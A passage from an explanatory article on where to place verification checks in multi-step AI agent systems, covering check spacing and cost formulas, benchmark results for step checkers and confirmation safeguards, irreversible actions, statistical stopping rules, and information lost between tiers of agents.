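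Aksu's odds law assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the generator's. Training can break this assumption even if it held at the start. Suppose a generator errs on 1% of steps, and a checker raises no false alarms but always misses one kind of error in ten, regardless of which errors the generator tends to make. Suppose training on the checker's verdicts then removes nine-tenths of the errors it catches and none of those it misses. In the last row, training also doubles the missed errors, because they receive full reward.

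| Generator | Errors per step | False-accept rate (α) | Success over 1,000 steps, no gate | Success with this checker as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 10% | 0.004% | 36% |
| Caught errors cut by nine-tenths | 0.19% | 53% | 15% | 37% |
| Missed errors also double | 0.29% | 69% | 5% | 13% |

In the middle row, training has made the generator much better on its own, but success with the gate has barely changed. Training has removed most of the errors that the gate could catch, and the errors in the checker's blind spot still limit success. A developer who combined the new error rate with the old α of 10% would expect the gated chain to succeed 83% of the time, but it would actually succeed 37% of the time.

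A different checker, kept out of training, could reach that 83% if it also missed 10% of errors and its misses were unrelated to the first checker's. The studies of shared mistakes suggest that a second language model would usually fall short of this.

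## Where should checks be placed, and what do they cost?

Most of the earlier examples have a check after every step and account only for the checker's mistakes. Checks also cost money, and a verdict from a language model can cost almost as much as the step it judges. In that case, checking every step nearly doubles the bill. Checking less often is cheaper, but the system then has to redo more work after each error.

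### The best distance between checks

Suppose a system runs k steps, checks the result, and redoes all k if the check finds an error. Let v be the cost of one check, measured in calls to the generator, and let ε be the error rate per step. Spread over the segment, the check adds v/k calls per step. The segment contains an error with probability of about kε, and redoing it takes k calls, which adds about kε calls per step. The extra cost per step is therefore roughly

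v/k + kε

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the best segment length is about

k = √(v/ε)

If a check takes one call and 1% of steps fail, the system should check every ten steps, which adds about 20% to the cost. The best interval grows with the square root of the check's cost, so a check that costs four times as much should run half as often.

Zhao and colleagues, who also proved the lower bound on sampling without feedback, derive the exact cost for a perfect check. One attempt at a segment costs k + v and passes with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a segment takes (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. A chain of n steps has n/k segments and costs

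T(k) = (n/k)(k + v)(1 − ε)^(−k)

The minimum lies at

k = ½(√(v² + 4v/b) − v), where b = −ln(1 − ε)

In the example this gives 9.5 steps, and segments of nine and ten steps cost exactly the same.

| Steps between checks | Expected cost of 1,000 steps, in calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,020 |
| 5 | 1,262 |
| 10 | 1,216 |
| 20 | 1,284 |
| 50 | 1,686 |
| 100 | 2,759 |
| 1,000 | about 23 million |

Checking at any interval from 5 to 20 steps costs at most 6% more than the minimum, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of the error rate.

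Computer engineers use a similar rule, due to J. W. Young, to decide how often a machine should save its work in case it crashes. Young's rule gives an interval of √(2v/ε), or about 14 steps here. A crash is obvious immediately and loses only the work since the last save, which averages half an interval, whereas a silent error goes unnoticed until the next check and loses the whole segment.

The square-root rule applies only if each check takes a fixed amount of effort, such as starting a test suite or interrupting a person. If a checker has to read every step, and its work is proportional to the number of steps, it is best to check after each one, because waiting doesn't reduce the checking and only adds rework.

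A fallible gate that uses little compute can also work alongside an occasional reliable check. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and a 5% error rate. The gate uses 0.2 calls, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, while a perfect check of a segment uses two calls. Perfect checks alone, placed every five steps, bring the total to 1.81 calls per step. Two gates on every step bring it to 1.63 but still leave a small risk of failure. One gate per step and a perfect check every 51 steps bring it to 1.41 with no risk of failure.

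### A test on GPT-6 Astra

To test these predictions, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work through chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. They estimated an error rate of 4.9% per step from a first set of chains, and found that a yes-or-no check by the model used the equivalent of 0.874 calls. They then committed to their predictions before running new chains.

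The predicted success rate without checks was 45%, and 51 of 100 chains succeeded. For perfect checks counted as 1, 4 and 16 calls each, the predicted best intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measured total calls were lowest at those intervals. When each check counted as one call and was run every four steps, the predicted total was 24.4 calls per chain and the measured total was 24.2.

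They also compared voting, step checks, segment checks and a combination on 100 new chains, with a target of at least 90% success. With each check counted as 0.874 calls, their rule chose a segment check every four steps. Of the policies shown to meet the target, this one used the fewest calls. It failed on one chain in 100 and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as predicted, compared with 16 for a chain with no checks.

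However, the segment check was a program that combined the known constants of several steps into a single multiplication and addition, then compared the result with the model's answer. The experiment assigned the check a cost but did not count this arithmetic as a model call. Such a program could have solved the whole task by itself. The experiment supports the cost formula, but it doesn't show that an agent doing ordinary work could get an equally reliable check for 0.874 calls.

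In a more natural test, Zhao and colleagues linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, where each problem needed the previous answer. Solving the whole chain in one call used 1,311 input tokens and got every answer right in 64 of 70 chains. Solving one problem at a time, with only the necessary earlier answer in view and a model checking after each problem, used 3,217 input tokens and got all 70 chains fully right. A version that had no checks but resent the full history at each step used 35,124 input tokens and got 65 chains fully right. Resending old text added far more to the input than checking did.

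### Steps that need more checking than others

Spacing checks evenly makes sense only if every part of a chain is equally risky. Suppose a chain has 900 easy steps that each fail 0.1% of the time and a run of 100 hard steps that each fail 9.1% of the time. The average failure rate is 1%. With a check every ten steps, at one call per check, the chain takes 1,286 calls. Checking every 30 steps in the easy part and every three in the hard part reduces the total to 1,136, which cuts the extra calls, beyond one per step, by about half.

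A developer rarely knows the hard steps in advance, but a small checker can help find them. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the same model picks the best. They tested this on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

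| Method | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Choose among three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Compare three actions at every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Compare three actions at every step, judged by an untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Compare actions only after a low score | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The last method compared alternatives at 3.4% of steps. In a preliminary test, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks when checks were limited to the steps where it was wrapping up its work, while checking at a fixed interval brought no such benefit. Comparing actions at every step may help little because, as with repairs, there are more good actions to spoil than bad ones to fix.

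The saving in cost is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The gain of 1.7 percentage points is only about nine tasks, and repeated runs without checking varied by about 1.4 points. Zou and colleagues also tuned the score threshold on 202 of the same tasks and left the small checker's own computing out of the cost. But a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount without separate tuning.

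Checks can also be placed according to what an action does. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated *mutating* actions, which change something outside the agent, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only gather information, such as looking up a booking. It compared agents' runs on simulated customer-service tasks with successful reference runs, and counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took. The table shows how much each extra or missing action lowered the odds of success.

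| Model | Airline: mutating | Airline: information only | Retail: mutating | Retail: information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

Part of this contrast comes from how the τ-Bench benchmark is scored. Success depends largely on the final state of a database, so an extra or missing change usually means failure. Counting lookups also doesn't show whether the agent misread what it found. An agent that overlooks "in thousands" makes its mistake while reading, but the mistake does no damage until the agent writes the figure into the spreadsheet, so a check just before the write can still catch it.

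SABER, the safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built on this finding, uses a second model to restate each mutating action in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before the action and removes old material from the conversation. With SABER, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose in relative terms by 28% on airline tasks, 11% on retail tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude's gains were 9% and 7%.

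These gains reflect all three protections, not just the confirmation. The user who confirmed each action was also simulated, and real people may pay less attention. Mutating actions made up 14% to 18% of steps, so a 1,000-step task could require about 160 confirmations, and a person may stop reading them after approving the first hundred.

### Actions that can't be undone

The spacing rule assumes the system can redo a failed segment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent can always discard part of its own context, but can only partly reverse its effects on the outside world. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself. By this definition, a database transaction with rollback is reversible and a sent email is not.

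An irreversible action needs to be checked before it happens, along with the earlier steps it depends on. Suppose a chain of 1,000 steps includes an irreversible action after every 50th step. The generator errs on 1% of steps, and the checker has the same α of 10% and β of 95% as before, whether it judges one step or 50. Its errors are independent.

| Where the system checks | Steps run, including retries | Checks run | Chance that all 20 actions are right |
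|---|---|---|---|
| Only before each irreversible action | 1,628 | 33 | 26% |
| After every step | 1,062 | 1,062 | 35% |
| Both | 1,172 | 1,194 | 89% |

When each step is already checked, adding a final check before each action raises success from 35% to 89% and increases the work by about 12%. The gain would be smaller if this final check tended to miss the same errors as the step checks.

Some systems enforce this kind of gate in software. *MemTX* (2026) describes an agent that can't issue a refund until it has formally committed its belief that the customer is eligible, though its reversible tools have no such gate. *Cordon* (2026) instead holds back external effects until the whole transaction passes its checks. While an email waits in an outbox, the agent can still cancel it and redo the work behind it. Once the email is sent, the system can only record what happened and try to compensate.

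Matching checks to the pending action also saves money. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies this to an agent's stored facts and reports 38% lower checking costs than verifying everything. In testing, the method allowed no harmful actions, but it let the agent proceed in only 44% of cases.

Few systems can undo a mistake that checks miss. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects outside the system, such as payments, were even rarer.

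### Knowing when to stop a run

A system can track a checker's scores over a whole run, rather than judge each step separately, and stop the run if it seems to be failing. Stopping at the first low score would wrongly end many long runs, because each score is another chance for a false alarm. If each score had an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm, 92% of faultless 50-step runs would be stopped.

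Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, set a limit on false alarms for the whole run. After each step, their method calculates

M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

and stops the run if M rises above a threshold. Suppose that half the scores in failing runs are low, compared with a tenth in successful runs, and that scores are independent. A low score then multiplies M by 5, and a high score multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, which is 1. M therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 can reach $20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would rise above $1. Stopping when M reaches 20 thus keeps false alarms to 5%, however long the run lasts. In this example, two low scores at the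 start are enough, since they bring M to 25.

Real scores are not independent, and nobody knows their exact probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore estimate M from past runs with known outcomes. They then record the highest value of M in each of a separate set of successful runs, and set the threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs, or 299 for a limit of 1%.

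On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the method was allowed to stop at most 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them and 78% of failing runs. Applying a fixed cutoff to the checker's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones, well over the limit. On a mathematics benchmark, stopping runs early kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Answering a random 84% of the questions would have done almost as well. The best result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

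The guarantee limits false alarms by setting a minimum for β, measured over whole runs, but it doesn't limit α, the rate of missed failures. A rule that never stopped a run would therefore satisfy it. On HotpotQA, α was 22% and β was 69%, about three times as high. A user can limit missed failures instead, but then nothing limits false alarms.

The limit also applies only to new runs that resemble those used to set the threshold. A new generator, a different kind of task or training against the checker could make new runs too different. Because the limit is an average, the method might still stop nearly every successful run on one unusual type of task. For very long chains, collecting even a few hundred successful runs could be difficult.

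### Which of a team's verdicts to check

When several agents vote on an answer, checking only close votes can miss errors that most of the agents share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows this by calculating results for nine simulated voters who answer yes or no, without running any language models. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases, misleading evidence raises every voter's error rate to 80% or 90%. A checker that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer.

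| Voters' error rate when evidence misleads | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 24% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking cases at random, because the most damaging errors lead voters to agree. All nine voters are right together in about 12.1% of cases and wrong together in 3.9%, so a unanimous answer is wrong 24% of the time. The best policy is to check unanimous votes first. The LEAD system described earlier has the same weakness as checking close votes, since it looks further ahead only when its first answers disagree.

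Finding the best policy requires measuring how often voters are wrong at each level of agreement, using cases with known answers. The checker must also not be misled by the same evidence as the voters. In the 80% case, if the checker were wrong whenever the evidence misled the voters, checking every vote would raise the error rate from 11.6% to 11.8%.

### What gets lost between agents

Dividing a task into smaller pieces, as MAKER did with its one-move calls, makes each piece easier to check. But when agents pass summaries up to other agents, each handover can lose information. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates that each added tier of agents loses about 46% of the findings that would otherwise reach the top. Summarising accounts for a loss of 43%, and misunderstood instructions for the rest. Two tiers would deliver 54% of the findings that a single agent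 would, three tiers 29% and four tiers 15%.

Giving each agent less to read doesn't make up for this in He's model. An agent that receives b items keeps each with a probability proportional to b^(−δ), where δ is about 0.34. If k tiers divide N findings evenly, b^k equals N, so applying the penalty k times gives N^(−δ). A single agent reading all N findings would face the same penalty, and the tiers add their own losses.

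The 43% figure comes from research agents using a search tool, not from summaries passed between agents. It is the share of 550 single-result searches in which the agent's next turn mentioned neither the result's address nor the distinctive words of its title. The measure therefore counts a result as lost even if the agent rightly ignored it as irrelevant or used it without naming it. Applying the figure to a hierarchy assumes that an agent treats another agent's report like a search result, although a report should contain much less irrelevant material.

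The estimate that about one brief in 16 is misunderstood comes from teams of agents, but most of the evidence for it comes from one software framework. The model also treats every misunderstood brief as a complete failure, so the actual loss from a tier could be well below 46%.

Extra tiers also have benefits, because each agent has less to read. If 1% of items are wrong, an agent that reads 400 findings has a 2% chance of seeing no errors, while one that reads 20 summaries has an 82% chance. This assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, although a false finding can easily end up in a summary. Tiers also save tokens, because no agent has to keep rereading a very long history. By He's estimate, two tiers deliver more than a single agent for the same money once a task involves about 400 findings.

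A checker that reads only the final report can't detect that an agent two tiers below dropped a finding. The best place to catch such an omission is the handover, where a checker can compare the summary with the findings it is supposed to contain.
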